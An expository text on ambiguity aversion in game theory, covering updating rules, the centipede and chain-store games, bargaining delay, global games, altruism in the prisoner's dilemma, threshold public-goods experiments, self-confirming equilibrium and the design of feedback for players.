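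The threshold is the same as in Rothe's example because cooperating again sacrifices 1 immediately and gains 3 later if the other player copies it. In longer games, a much smaller probability can be enough. A player who defects early loses the benefits of cooperation for many rounds, so even a self-interested player has reason to imitate the special type until near the end.

Dow and Werlang link their result to this theory, but the two differ in what players believe. In the 1982 theory, beliefs are ordinary probabilities, and players revise them correctly as the game proceeds. Rothe objects that the theory requires a researcher to specify the special types before seeing how people play, and that those types are not truly irrational, because they behave like rational players with different preferences.

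Rothe's theory shows how difficult it is to use ambiguity to avoid specifying the types. In this theory, players assume the worst of a non-rational opponent. The worst such an opponent can do in round two is defect, whatever happened in round one, so rational players defect in both rounds. To get cooperation, Rothe has to add the specific belief that non-rational opponents copy, which he concedes is as difficult to justify as the special types.

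### When players revise their beliefs

In Dow and Werlang's definition, a strategy is a complete plan that a player chooses in advance. A game in extensive form also specifies who moves when and what each player knows at the time, so theorists can ask whether players would carry out their plans, and ambiguity-averse players might not.

Lo illustrates the problem with a version of Ellsberg's single urn. Someone who thinks the probability of black is between 1/6 and 1/2 prefers to bet on red. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. Under the updating rule Lo uses, she keeps only the distribution that made this news most likely, in which black has probability 1/2. The probability of red is now (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5 and that of black is 3/5, so she wants to switch to black.

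Lo therefore accepts a strategy as part of an equilibrium only if the player would still want to follow it at every point she expects to reach. *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2017) instead assumes consistent planning, in which players foresee how their preferences will change and choose the best plan they will actually carry out.

Eichberger and colleagues use an updating rule that leaves a player's attitude to ambiguity, γ/(γ + λ), unchanged. Only the amount of ambiguity, δ = γ + λ, changes. If the player's estimate gave probability p to the moves she has now seen, the new amount is

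δ / (δ + (1 − δ)p)

If δ is 0.1, it stays at 0.1 after a move the player expected with probability one, rises to about 0.18 after a move she gave an even chance, and rises to 1 after a complete surprise. In Rothe's theory, a player's doubt about the opponent's rationality grows according to the same formula. Eichberger and Kelsey (2004), in *Sequential Two-Player Games with Ambiguity*, point out that ambiguous beliefs have the advantage that a player can sometimes update them even after a move she gave no weight to. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, gives no answer in that case.

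Lo's condition removes cooperation from the two-round dilemma. If a player might cooperate in round one, the other must be ready to respond optimally in round two, which means defecting, so early cooperation brings no reward. Werlang (2000), in *A notion of subgame perfect Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, adapts backward induction to allow for ambiguity at each step and finds that players may still cooperate in the early rounds of a repeated dilemma. This is worthwhile only if their beliefs about later rounds depend on what they do in earlier ones.

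Even under Lo's strict condition, ambiguity aversion can help players who move in turn. In one of his games, player 1 can end the game with 1 for each player or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 then has a safe option that gives her 1,000 and player 1 a billion, and two gambles whose payoffs depend on a further choice by player 1. If she assigns an ordinary probability to that choice, at least one gamble is better for her than the safe option, so she gambles and player 1 gets nothing. Expecting this, player 1 ends the game immediately. But if player 2 is averse to ambiguity, she judges each gamble by its own worst case and takes the safe option. Player 1 can then safely pass her the move, and both are much better off.

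### The chain store and the centipede

The chain-store paradox, which Selten described in 1978, is another case where backward induction seems to give the wrong answer. A chain with shops in 20 towns faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than sharing the market, but one might expect it to fight early on to deter later competitors. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why backward induction rules this out. In the last town the chain has no one left to deter, so it shares the market. Fighting in the 19th town can't change that, so the chain shares the market there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters.

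Werlang shows that ambiguity can explain why competitors stay out even when there is only one town. Suppose a competitor gains 2 by entering if the chain shares the market and loses 2 if the chain fights. A competitor that expects the chain to share, but pessimistically gives weight γ to a fight, values entering at 2(1 − γ) − 2γ = 2 − 4γ. When γ is above 1/2, this is less than the zero from staying out, so the competitor stays out even if the chain has no reputation for fighting.

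Pessimism does not explain behaviour in the centipede game, where two players take turns and either can end the game on their turn. This version has four turns and follows the pattern of payoffs in Rothe's example:

| Turn | Who moves | Ann's payoff if the game ends here | Ben's payoff if the game ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Ben | 3 | 6 |
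| Nobody stops | – | 6 | 5 |

Ben would stop at turn 4, because he gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. Ann foresees this, so she would stop at turn 3. Ben foresees that, so he would stop at turn 2, and Ann therefore stops at turn 1. Both would get more if they continued to turn 3. In experiments, players usually continue for a while.

Continuing benefits the other player, and it is more attractive if the other will continue too. The players' choices are therefore strategic complements, and pessimism discourages cooperation. A pessimistic Ann stops at turn 3 because she expects Ben to stop at turn 4, and her doubts give her more reason to stop. Eichberger and colleagues find that the only equilibrium between ambiguity-averse players has no cooperation, and Rothe's theory gives the same result. Lo proves more generally that if two players move in turn and see all earlier moves, any equilibrium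 in his theory leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Werlang's backward-working theory does not explain the experiments either, but he notes that he, James Dow and Orioli had explained them in 1996 using equilibria that do not meet its stricter conditions.

Optimism can sustain cooperation. If Ann expects Ben to stop at turn 4, continuing at turn 3 is worth

3(1 − λ) + 6λ = 3 + 3λ

If λ is 1/3 or more, this is at least the 4 she gets by stopping. Ben then expects to reach turn 4, so continuing at turn 2 is worth 6 − 3γ to him. Because γ can be at most 2/3, this is at least the 4 he gets by stopping. Ann also prefers to continue at turn 1, so there is an equilibrium in which the game lasts until turn 4. Eichberger and colleagues likewise find that moderate optimism is enough for cooperation.

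They also show that a game of this kind may have no equilibrium in which players follow definite plans, although ordinary expected utility players always have one. The four-turn game is an example when γ = λ = 0.1 for both players:

- **Ann continues and expects Ben to continue at turn 2.** When he does, her λ stays at 0.1 and she stops at turn 3. Ben foresees this and would rather stop at turn 2.
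- **Ann continues and expects Ben to stop at turn 2.** If he continues, the surprise raises her λ to 0.5, so she continues at turn 3. Ben foresees this and would rather continue at turn 2.
- **Ben expects Ann to stop at turn 1.** If she continues, the surprise makes him optimistic enough to continue as well. Ann foresees this and would rather continue at turn 1.

The length of the game can also matter. Rothe (1999), in *Rationality, Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium Concepts in Normal and Extensive Form Games*, limits how pessimistic players can be about non-rational opponents and finds an equilibrium of the centipede game that lies between stopping at once and continuing to the end. *Uncertainty Aversion and Backward Induction* finds that when the game is sufficiently long, players in this equilibrium continue early on and stop later.

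### Delay in bargaining

Optimism can make both players better off in the centipede game, but it can be costly in bargaining. Standard theory predicts that bargainers will agree immediately, since delay wastes money and each can foresee what the other would accept. But negotiations between unions and employers often last a long time and involve strikes. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that optimists start with ambitious demands, hoping for a large gain, and become more reasonable when the other side refuses.

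For example, suppose a union can either accept a deal worth 50 now or demand 80. It knows that if the employer refuses the demand, it will have to settle for 45 after a strike. If the union expects a refusal, making the demand is worth 45(1 − λ) + 80λ = 45 + 35λ to it. This exceeds 50 when λ is above 1/7, so even modest optimism can cause a strike from which the union expects to gain nothing.

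## Ambiguity about payoffs and about the other player's type

In the games so far, the players know what every outcome is worth to each of them and are unsure only of what the others will do. In practice, players are often unsure of the payoffs too. A firm may have no idea what a rival's costs are, and countries that share a fishery may not know how small a catch would let the stock recover.

Ambiguity about payoffs usually creates ambiguity about actions. Suppose a rival firm produces a lot if its costs are low and little if they are high. Someone who cannot assign probabilities to the rival's costs cannot assign them to its output either, even if she knows how its output depends on its costs.

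*Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2016) studies games in which the only ambiguity is about players' types. Players know each other's strategies but not each other's types, and without uncertainty about types, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In one example, Ann is one of two types, I or II, and only she knows which. She can quit, which gives her 1 and the others nothing, or play. If she plays, Ben can take a safe 1 or bet that she is type I, and Carla can take a safe 1 or bet that she is type II. A bet gives 2.5 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Ann gets 2 if both take the safe 1 and nothing otherwise.

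If Ben and Carla both give type I the probability p, Ben plays safe only if p is at most 0.4, and Carla only if p is at least 0.6. At least one of them therefore bets, so Ann quits. Suppose instead that they think p could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and judge each bet by its worst case. Each bet is then worth 0.75, so both play safe, Ann plays, and all three are better off than if she had quit. Hanany and colleagues use a smoother rule than this worst-case (maxmin) one, but the reasoning is the same. Ann's choice changes because the others are ambiguity-averse, whatever her own attitude to ambiguity. Hanany and colleagues also prove that if only one player has a real choice to make, ordinary probabilities can explain any behaviour that ambiguity aversion leads to.

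Doubts about other players' types are harmless when those types don't affect what players should do. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) gives the example of people choosing where to meet. Each wants to be where most of the others are, and their types matter only for breaking ties. If everyone expects to meet at the same place, not knowing the others' types gives nobody a reason to go elsewhere.

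### How doubts about a project stop people investing

Ambiguity about payoffs can also destroy cooperation. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) gives an example in which many people each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and not investing pays 0. The project succeeds only if more than two thirds of the people invest and conditions are good, which has probability 1/2. Without further information, there are two equilibria, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does.

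Now suppose each person privately receives good or bad news about the conditions, and the news is correct with probability p. Nobody knows p, which could be anything from 1/2 (useless) to 1 (always right), and everyone judges investing by the worst possible p. For a person with bad news, the worst case is that the news is always right, so she does not invest. For a person with good news, the worst case is that the news is useless. Half of the others will then have bad news and will not invest, so the project will fail. She therefore does not invest either, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

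Cooperation fails because people treat bad news as reliable and good news as unreliable. If everyone knew that the news was useless, they could all ignore it and invest, and if they knew that it was always right, they could all invest on good news. Ambiguity about payoffs also creates ambiguity about the other players' types. A person with good news knows that people with bad news stay out, but she cannot tell how many of them there are.

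This is a simple global game, a kind of game that Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, in which each player receives an imprecise private signal about the payoffs. In Ui's main example, not investing pays 0 and investing pays

θ + l − 1

where θ is the quality of the project and l is the share of the others who invest. If players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. With private signals, a player who thinks θ is below 0 does not invest, whatever the others do. A player with a slightly better signal realises that many others may have such low signals, so she does not invest either, and the same reasoning then applies to players with somewhat better signals. In the same way, players who think θ is above 1 always invest, which encourages those with slightly lower signals to join them.

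If the signals are precise enough, the two chains of reasoning lead to the same cutoff, and players invest only if their signal is above it. When signals are almost exact, the cutoff is 0.5. A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff expects half of the others to invest, so her expected payoff from investing is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

Ui then assumes that players do not know how precise the signals are. At every step, each player uses the precision that makes investing look worst. Ui proves that the highest equilibrium cutoff is then the highest one that any of the possible precisions would produce on its own. For example, suppose players know that θ is normally distributed with mean 0.6 and variance 0.5:

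| Variance of the error in the signals | Lowest signal at which players invest |
|---|---|
| Almost zero | 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Unknown, from almost zero to 0.5 | 0.50 |

Players who know that their signals are poor are more willing to invest, because they rely more on the average project, which is worth investing in if half of the others invest. Players who do not know the quality of their signals are less willing, because they treat a below-average signal as exact.

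### When ambiguity prevents a crisis

Ambiguity reduces investment here because not investing is safe: it pays the same whatever happens. If the safe action prevents a crisis, ambiguity makes the crisis less likely. For example, speculators who attack a currency pay a fixed cost and profit only if enough others attack too, while staying out is safe. Ui finds that fewer speculators attack when the quality of their news is more ambiguous. Before Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, its central bank hid how much of its foreign reserves it had spent. Ui's model implies that if the bank had not hidden this, more speculators would have attacked and the currency would have fallen sooner.

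Creditors deciding whether to renew a loan are in the opposite position. Taking the collateral is safe and renewing is risky, so ambiguity makes a crisis more likely. Suppose the collateral is worth 0.7 of what a successful project would pay, and the project survives if the share of creditors who withdraw is below its strength θ. If creditors know how precise their signals of θ are, projects with θ above 0.7 survive, whatever the precision. If the signals have a standard error of 0.5 but creditors think it could be as high as 1, only projects with θ above about 0.8 survive.

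Both cases follow the rule for strategic complements. Attacks help other speculators and renewals help other creditors, and ambiguity makes both less common. The cases differ only in how they affect the public, which gains when creditors cooperate and loses when speculators cooperate. Ui assumes maxmin players and expects the effects to be weaker if people are less averse to ambiguity.

### Doubts about a partner's altruism

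Ambiguity about a partner's type can also affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about the other player's actions cannot make a selfish player cooperate in a single round, but players who care about each other may cooperate if their expectations are right. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses players who do not know how much the other cares. The four payoffs have standard names:

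| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each player values an outcome at her own payoff plus α times the other's, where α measures her altruism and only she knows it. Cooperating costs her T − R if the other cooperates and P − S if the other defects. It raises the other's payoff by R − S in the first case and by T − P in the second. If she gives the other a probability q of cooperating, she cooperates when

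α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

The right-hand side is her expected cost divided by the other player's expected benefit. Hashidate proves that whatever the players believe about each other's altruism, there is an equilibrium where both follow a cutoff rule of this kind.

The effect of q depends on whether temptation, T − R, is larger than fear, P − S. If temptation is smaller, cooperating is more worthwhile when the other player cooperates too, so cooperation is a strategic complement; if temptation is larger, cooperation is a strategic substitute. In the previous section's dilemma, both differences are 1, so q has no effect and any player with α of at least 1/3 cooperates.

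With payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, fear exceeds temptation and the cutoff is (2 − q)/(2 + q). If Ann has α = 0.6, she cooperates when q is at least 1/2. She defects if she knows that Ben is selfish, but cooperates if she does not know his type and thinks he will cooperate with probability 0.8. Uncertainty about his type therefore sustains her cooperation, but ambiguity aversion can undo it. If she puts weight γ on Ben defecting, her effective probability that he cooperates is 0.8(1 − γ), so she defects once γ exceeds 0.375.

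Hashidate also shows that when T − R ≤ P − S, the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about altruism can support two equilibria. With the payoffs just given, suppose α is equally likely to be any value between 1/3 and 1. If everyone expects cooperation, even the least altruistic players cooperate. If everyone expects defection, nobody cooperates, except possibly someone with α of exactly 1. The second equilibrium is fragile, because if players expected 10% to cooperate, about 14% would, and expectations would keep rising. When T − R ≥ P − S, there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

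To model ambiguity aversion, Hashidate assumes that players distrust their estimate of the other player's altruism and shift it towards less altruistic types, more so when they are less confident in it. He concludes that cooperation collapses when confidence falls below a threshold, even if the original estimate was correct. But in his numerical example (T = 10, R = 5, P = 1, S = 0), temptation exceeds fear, and he shows earlier that players with such payoffs need less altruism to cooperate when they expect less cooperation. His conclusion therefore requires fear to exceed temptation.

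Neo-additive beliefs with λ = 0 show the difference. The table gives the highest share of players who cooperate in a symmetric equilibrium, with α spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 in the first example and from 1/9 to 1 in the second:

| γ | Fear exceeds temptation (2, 1, 0, −2) | Temptation exceeds fear (10, 5, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% |

The numbers in brackets are T, R, P and S. Doubts about the partner's type affect these players only by changing what they expect the partner to do, so the rule for substitutes and complements still applies.

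Little evidence yet covers the range where two equilibria are possible. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as R rose from 3 to 6, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. Temptation was larger than fear until R reached 6, when the two became equal. He proposes comparing people who are equally altruistic and have the same expectations but differ in how confident they are.

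### Dangers with an unknown threshold

In many collective problems, such as avoiding a disaster, people do not know how much they must contribute in total to succeed. If they fall just short, their contributions may be wasted. Some models treat this ignorance as ordinary risk. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) represents complete ignorance of the threshold for success by giving every value the same probability, and *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) draws the chance of loss from a uniform distribution. This may be misleading, because most people in Ellsberg's urn problem prefer known even odds to unknown ones.

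Ambiguity about the threshold should raise or lower contributions depending on whether the players can jointly meet the highest possible threshold, which is the worst case. A pessimist has a strong reason to help meet it if they can, but no reason to give anything if they can't.

Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, tested a case where the group could afford to reach the threshold. They put 1,500 people, a representative sample of Spain's population, into groups of five and gave each person €5. A thief might steal all the money, but the members could contribute to a fund to reduce the risk. The fund needed either €5 or €10 in total. If it reached the required amount, the probability of losing everything was 0.1, and otherwise it was 0.9.

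In the baseline, participants knew these probabilities and knew that the two thresholds were equally likely. In other versions they did not know the odds of the two thresholds, or knew only that the probability of loss was at most 0.2 with enough money in the fund and at least 0.8 without it, or both. The next table shows why maxmin theory predicts that ambiguity will encourage giving. It applies to a risk-neutral, self-interested player who expects each of the other four to give €2:

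| What is ambiguous | Value of giving €2 | Value of giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Threshold | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability of loss | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.4 | 0 |

In the experiment, ambiguity had no measurable effect on how much people gave. The average was €2.75 in the baseline and between €2.64 and €2.77 in the other versions, with a margin of error of about €0.20 for each comparison. Participants who were averse to ambiguity in a separate test gave less when both the threshold and the probability of loss were ambiguous, although maxmin theory predicts they would give more.

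The result is weaker evidence against the theory than the large sample suggests. An average contribution of €2.75 comes to almost €14 per group, already more than the highest threshold, so pessimists had little reason to contribute more. The instructions also did not point out that some of the probabilities were unknown. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that people may form the same rough impression from a range as from an exact number, or that they were already so unsure about the other players that further ambiguity made little difference.

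In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) found that contributions did fall with ambiguity. They gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could contribute €0, €2 or €4. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the remaining groups, a student who did not know the purpose had distributed 52 balls among these 13 values however he or she liked, and a draw from those balls set the threshold.

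| Threshold | Average group total | Lowest and highest total | Groups reaching €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | €121.2 | €120–126 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds | €101.4 | €58–122 | 2 of 10 |
| Unknown odds | €83.0 | €26–118 | 0 of 10 |

In this experiment, the worst case was a threshold of €240, which a group could meet only by contributing all its money. Even a group that decided jointly would therefore contribute less under ambiguity. If its best estimate was that all 13 thresholds were equally likely, such a group would do best to contribute €100 with no ambiguity, €80 at γ = 0.5, €40 at γ = 0.8 and nothing at γ = 1.

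The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Dannenberg and colleagues' clearest result is that groups gave more when they knew the threshold, and the Spanish experiment had no version with a known threshold. Both experiments also compared known odds with unknown odds. The Spanish experiment showed no difference. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, the fall from €101.4 to €83.0 was not statistically significant once they allowed for how the groups had begun.

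The repeated rounds probably also matter. Groups gave similar amounts in round one, between €10.6 and €11.8 on average, and the gap appeared in later rounds. After the game, 40% of the students who had faced unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% of those with known odds and 3% of those with a known threshold. Participants in the Spanish experiment chose only once, so they could not react to each other.

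The width of the ambiguous range can affect cooperation too. In *Sharing information and threshold ambiguity in public bads prevention* (Islam, Tanaka and Kotani, 2024), 400 Japanese students played ten rounds in groups of five. Defecting earned a student 60 points, and everyone in the group earned 185 points if the number of defectors did not exceed a threshold. Students cooperated 42% of the time when they knew the threshold was two, 32% when they knew only that it was between one and three, and 44% when it could be anything from zero to four. In both ambiguous versions, cooperation was about 11 percentage points lower when students first shared their guesses about the threshold.

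Standard theory does not easily explain the rise. A self-interested student should cooperate only if the chance that their choice decides between success and failure is at least 60/185, or about 0.32. If all five thresholds are equally likely, that chance is 0.2, whatever the others do. Pessimism could explain why some cooperated, since a threshold of zero makes everyone's cooperation essential, but a student who doubted even one of the others would then have no reason to cooperate. *Public goods game with ambiguous threshold* (Kishishita and Ozaki, 2020) presents a theoretical model that uses Choquet expected utility and, according to Islam and colleagues, predicts that ambiguity reduces cooperation.

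### Doubts about others and doubts about the stakes

If a player is unsure what the others will do, the effect of pessimism on her contribution depends on whether actions are substitutes or complements. If she is unsure about the payoffs, the effect depends on whether her effort achieves more or less in bad circumstances.

The public good game from the earlier worked examples shows that the two kinds of ambiguity can move contributions in opposite directions. At γ = 0.5, doubts about the other neighbour raise each contribution from 4 to 4.8. If the neighbours instead trust each other but fear that every unit of the good is worth 3 less to each of them than they thought, each gives 3.5. With both doubts at once, each gives 4.2, close to the original 4.

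Ambiguity about the stakes can also increase contributions. If the neighbours are building a flood defence and fear that the flood could be worse than they expect, they give more because each contribution prevents more damage in the worst case, provided that the defence would still hold.

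## Whether players learn their way out of ambiguity

Ambiguity about other players should fade as people learn from experience, for example if the same drivers play Chicken every day. A common justification for Nash equilibrium relies on this kind of learning. Suppose many people play the same game, everyone can see how often people in each role have chosen each strategy, and these frequencies have stopped changing. Everyone's beliefs are then correct, and if everyone chooses a best response, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

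Players often see only part of what the others do, not all of it as the argument assumes. A firm may know its own sales but not its rivals' output, and nobody can observe how a rival would have reacted to a price that no one charged.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs that fit everything the player observes but may be wrong about anything else. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because correct beliefs fit whatever players observe, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

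For example, suppose either of two partners can end a joint venture, after which an arbitrator awards the assets to one of them. Each partner would end it if she thought she had at least an even chance of getting the assets. Neither does, because each is convinced that the arbitrator would choose the other. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither finds out as long as the venture continues. In a Nash equilibrium they would have to agree about the arbitrator, so at least one would end the venture. *Selfconfirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2012) analyses a three-player game with this structure.

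### Why untried options stay ambiguous

The partners hold definite beliefs, so they face no ambiguity. But a player who realises that her evidence is incomplete faces ambiguity, because several patterns of behaviour fit what she has seen. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015), the published version of the same work, adds ambiguity aversion to self-confirming equilibrium. A player who has long used one strategy learns its average payoff, but she may learn little about the strategies she has not tried.

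The 2012 draft illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red, 30 blue and 30 yellow balls. The bettors do not know these numbers and learn only whether they have won. Someone who always bets on red eventually learns that red wins a third of the time, but as far as she knows, the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. She then has the same information as a bettor facing Ellsberg's single urn, so if she dislikes ambiguity she keeps betting on red. Someone who started with blue keeps betting on blue for the same reason.

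The main example in both versions is a game in which player 1 can take a safe payment of, say, 1.2 or play one of two guessing games. In each guessing game, she chooses heads or tails and wins the larger prize if her choice matches her opponent's. The prizes are 2 and 1 in the low-stakes game and 4 and 0 in the high-stakes game. The opponents want to avoid a match, so in equilibrium they choose heads half the time. The low-stakes game is then worth 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game 2.

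A player with no aversion to ambiguity always ends up in the high-stakes game, because she can choose the side she thinks likelier and expect at least 2, whatever she believes about her opponents there. A player who has long played for low stakes may stay where she is. If she thinks heads and tails are equally likely in the high-stakes game, but has a doubt of γ about this estimate and no optimism, she values that game at 2 − 2γ. She knows her usual game is worth 1.5, so she stays if γ is at least 1/4. A player who has always taken the safe payment of 1.2 knows nothing about either game. She values the low-stakes game at 1.5 − 0.5γ and the high-stakes game at 2 − 2γ, so she keeps taking the safe payment if γ is at least 0.6.

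Battigalli and colleagues prove a general result of this kind with a smoother rule. If players observe their own payoffs, greater ambiguity aversion never eliminates a self-confirming equilibrium and may add new ones. They call this a kind of status quo bias. Pozzi's *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (2025) finds the same bias when players consider more extreme possibilities than before, even if they are only mildly averse to ambiguity.

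In some games, however, experience removes the effects of ambiguity. The 2012 draft proves that if players observe their payoffs, and what they learn about the other players does not depend on their own choices, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual swerving in Chicken therefore cannot persist after long experience, no matter how averse to ambiguity the drivers are.

The stag hunt is different if hunters see only their own catch. A hare hunter always gets 6, so he learns nothing about the others. Suppose that in a large population 80% hunt stag and pairs meet at random. Stag hunters learn that they get 8 on average. A hare hunter may correctly estimate that 80% hunt stag, but if his γ is 0.25 or more, he values hunting stag at 8(1 − γ), which is at most 6. Both habits can therefore persist, although the hare hunters would gain by switching. Without ambiguity, they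 would switch unless they badly underestimated how many others hunt stag.

Patience and shared information could weaken this attachment to familiar options. The theory assumes that players care only about the current round, so they never try something just to learn about it. More patient players might, although Pozzi notes that those who are more averse to uncertainty stop experimenting sooner. The theory also assumes that players rely only on their own experience. A public record of how others had done in the high-stakes game would show that its average payoff is 2.

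They might also hedge. A player who tosses a coin to choose heads or tails in the high-stakes game has an expected payoff of 2 whatever her opponents do. The 2012 draft proves that when players can commit to such a toss, ambiguity aversion adds no equilibria in two-player games with observed payoffs. Commitment matters because the player faces an ambiguous bet again once the coin has landed, and may want to back out.

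Lehrer's *Partially Specified Probabilities* (2012) describes incomplete evidence in another way. According to De Marco and Romaniello's *On Games and Equilibria with Coherent Lower Expectations* (2015), Lehrer's players know only the averages of certain quantities that depend on the others' strategies, and they judge each option by the worst behaviour that fits those averages. A firm might know that a rival produces 4 units on average, but not whether it always produces 4 or alternates between 2 and 6. De Marco and Romaniello extend the theory to players who know only that an average is at least a certain amount.

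### Choosing what players learn

If incomplete evidence lets ambiguity persist, someone who controls the evidence can influence how people play. In *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, Koessler and Pahlke (2025) study how an organiser, such as a regulator or an online platform, might do this. They imagine a spreadsheet with a row for every past play of a game and a column for each role. The organiser can publish it in full, delete columns or replace them with a summary, such as whether at least three people volunteered.

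Let s be the list of everyone's strategies and s₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i. A feedback function φᵢ gives the message φᵢ(s) that player i receives. The behaviour of the others that is consistent with this message forms the set

Σᵢ(s) = all s′₋ᵢ for which φᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ) = φᵢ(s)

In a maxmin self-confirming equilibrium s*, each player i's strategy has the highest worst-case payoff over Σᵢ(s*), the set of opponents' strategies consistent with what player i observes. With full feedback, this set contains only what the others actually do, so the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. With no feedback, it contains everything the others could do, so players choose maximin strategies. Raising γ from 0 to 1 in equilibrium under ambiguity has an effect similar to removing feedback, but in maxmin self-confirming equilibrium the amount of ambiguity depends on what players can observe. This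 partly answers the complaint that the theory leaves γ unexplained.

Ignorance can benefit everyone, as one of Koessler and Pahlke's examples shows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 4 | 3, 7 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 5, 2 |

Both players randomise in the only Nash equilibrium, and they get 2.6 and 3.25 on average. If the row player learns nothing about the column player, she chooses Top, because its worst payoff is 2 and Bottom's is −1. The column player sees this and chooses Right, so they get 3 and 7.

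### A volunteer's dilemma

In a volunteer's dilemma, a few people must give something up to provide a benefit to everyone. Koessler and Pahlke consider a group of ten in which each volunteer succeeds with probability 1/2. Everyone gets a benefit of 1 if at least one volunteer succeeds. With k volunteers, the probability of this is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, so the first volunteer raises the chance of success by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/8.

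If volunteering costs 1/3, only the first volunteer gains more than that, so exactly one person volunteers in a Nash equilibrium where nobody randomises. The group would do best with four volunteers, because each increase in the chance of success benefits all ten people.

Now suppose people learn only whether there was at least one volunteer. If four people volunteer, each of them knows she could be the only one. In that worst case, volunteering raises the chance of success by 1/2, so she is willing to pay 1/3. The other six know that somebody else volunteers. In their worst case there is exactly one volunteer, and joining would add only 1/4, so they do not join.

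If people learn nothing at all, everyone fears that nobody else will volunteer, and all ten do. The group's total benefit minus its total cost is then lower than with four volunteers. When volunteering costs 1/10, a message about whether there were at least three volunteers works in the same way:

| What people learn | Volunteers at cost 1/3 | Group's net benefit | Volunteers at cost 1/10 | Group's net benefit |
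|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 4.67 | 3 | 8.45 |
| Whether there were enough for a Nash equilibrium | 4 | 8.04 | 6 | 9.24 |
| Nothing | 10 | 6.66 | 10 | 8.99 |

The middle row shows the best outcome the message allows. At a cost of 1/3, the same message supports any number of volunteers from one to ten, so the organiser cannot be sure of getting four. If the organiser wants only one volunteer, different feedback can avoid this problem. One person learns nothing about the others and therefore volunteers. The others learn only what she does, so they leave the job to her. Koessler and Pahlke prove that this is the only equilibrium under this feedback.

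More volunteers do not always make a group better off. In the classic volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is always enough. Coarse feedback can lead everyone to volunteer, which gives each player 1 − c, where 1 is the benefit and c is the cost of volunteering. Players get the same payoff on average in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where each volunteers with the same probability. The extra volunteering only removes the risk that nobody volunteers.

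### Transparency and public goods

Koessler and Pahlke also study contributions of any size between 0 and 1. In their model, people learn the exact size of a contribution if it is below a threshold. Otherwise, they learn only that it is at or above the threshold, so a lower threshold makes the feedback coarser.

They prove that coarser feedback raises contributions when contributions are strategic substitutes. For example, suppose each of five neighbours is willing to contribute until the total reaches 2. With full feedback, each gives 0.4 in the symmetric equilibrium. If the feedback threshold is 0.3, each fears that the other four give only 1.2 in total, so each gives 0.8. If the threshold is 0.25 or lower, each gives 1.

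With strategic complements, coarser feedback can lower the highest equilibrium contribution but never raise it. Suppose everyone in a stag hunt hunts stag, but the published record gives only a lower bound on how often people do so. A fully pessimistic hunter keeps hunting stag if that bound is at least 60%. If the record shows only "more than half", he switches to hare, and cooperation breaks down even though everyone had been cooperating.

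A flood wall that is useful only when nearly finished presents two problems. Full feedback on others' contributions encourages people to free-ride once the wall is nearly complete. But if contributing fully without help would leave a person worse off, people who learn nothing about others' contributions will not contribute. The organiser does best to reveal that others are giving a substantial amount without revealing how much.

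### Collusion between firms

Coarse feedback can also help firms collude without any agreement. In the earlier duopoly, where the price is 12 minus total output, each firm produces 4 in the Nash equilibrium and 3 under collusion. If each firm learns only that its rival produces between 0 and 6, the worst case is 6, and the best response to 6 is to produce 3. Both firms therefore produce the collusive amount, and Koessler and Pahlke prove that this is the only equilibrium.

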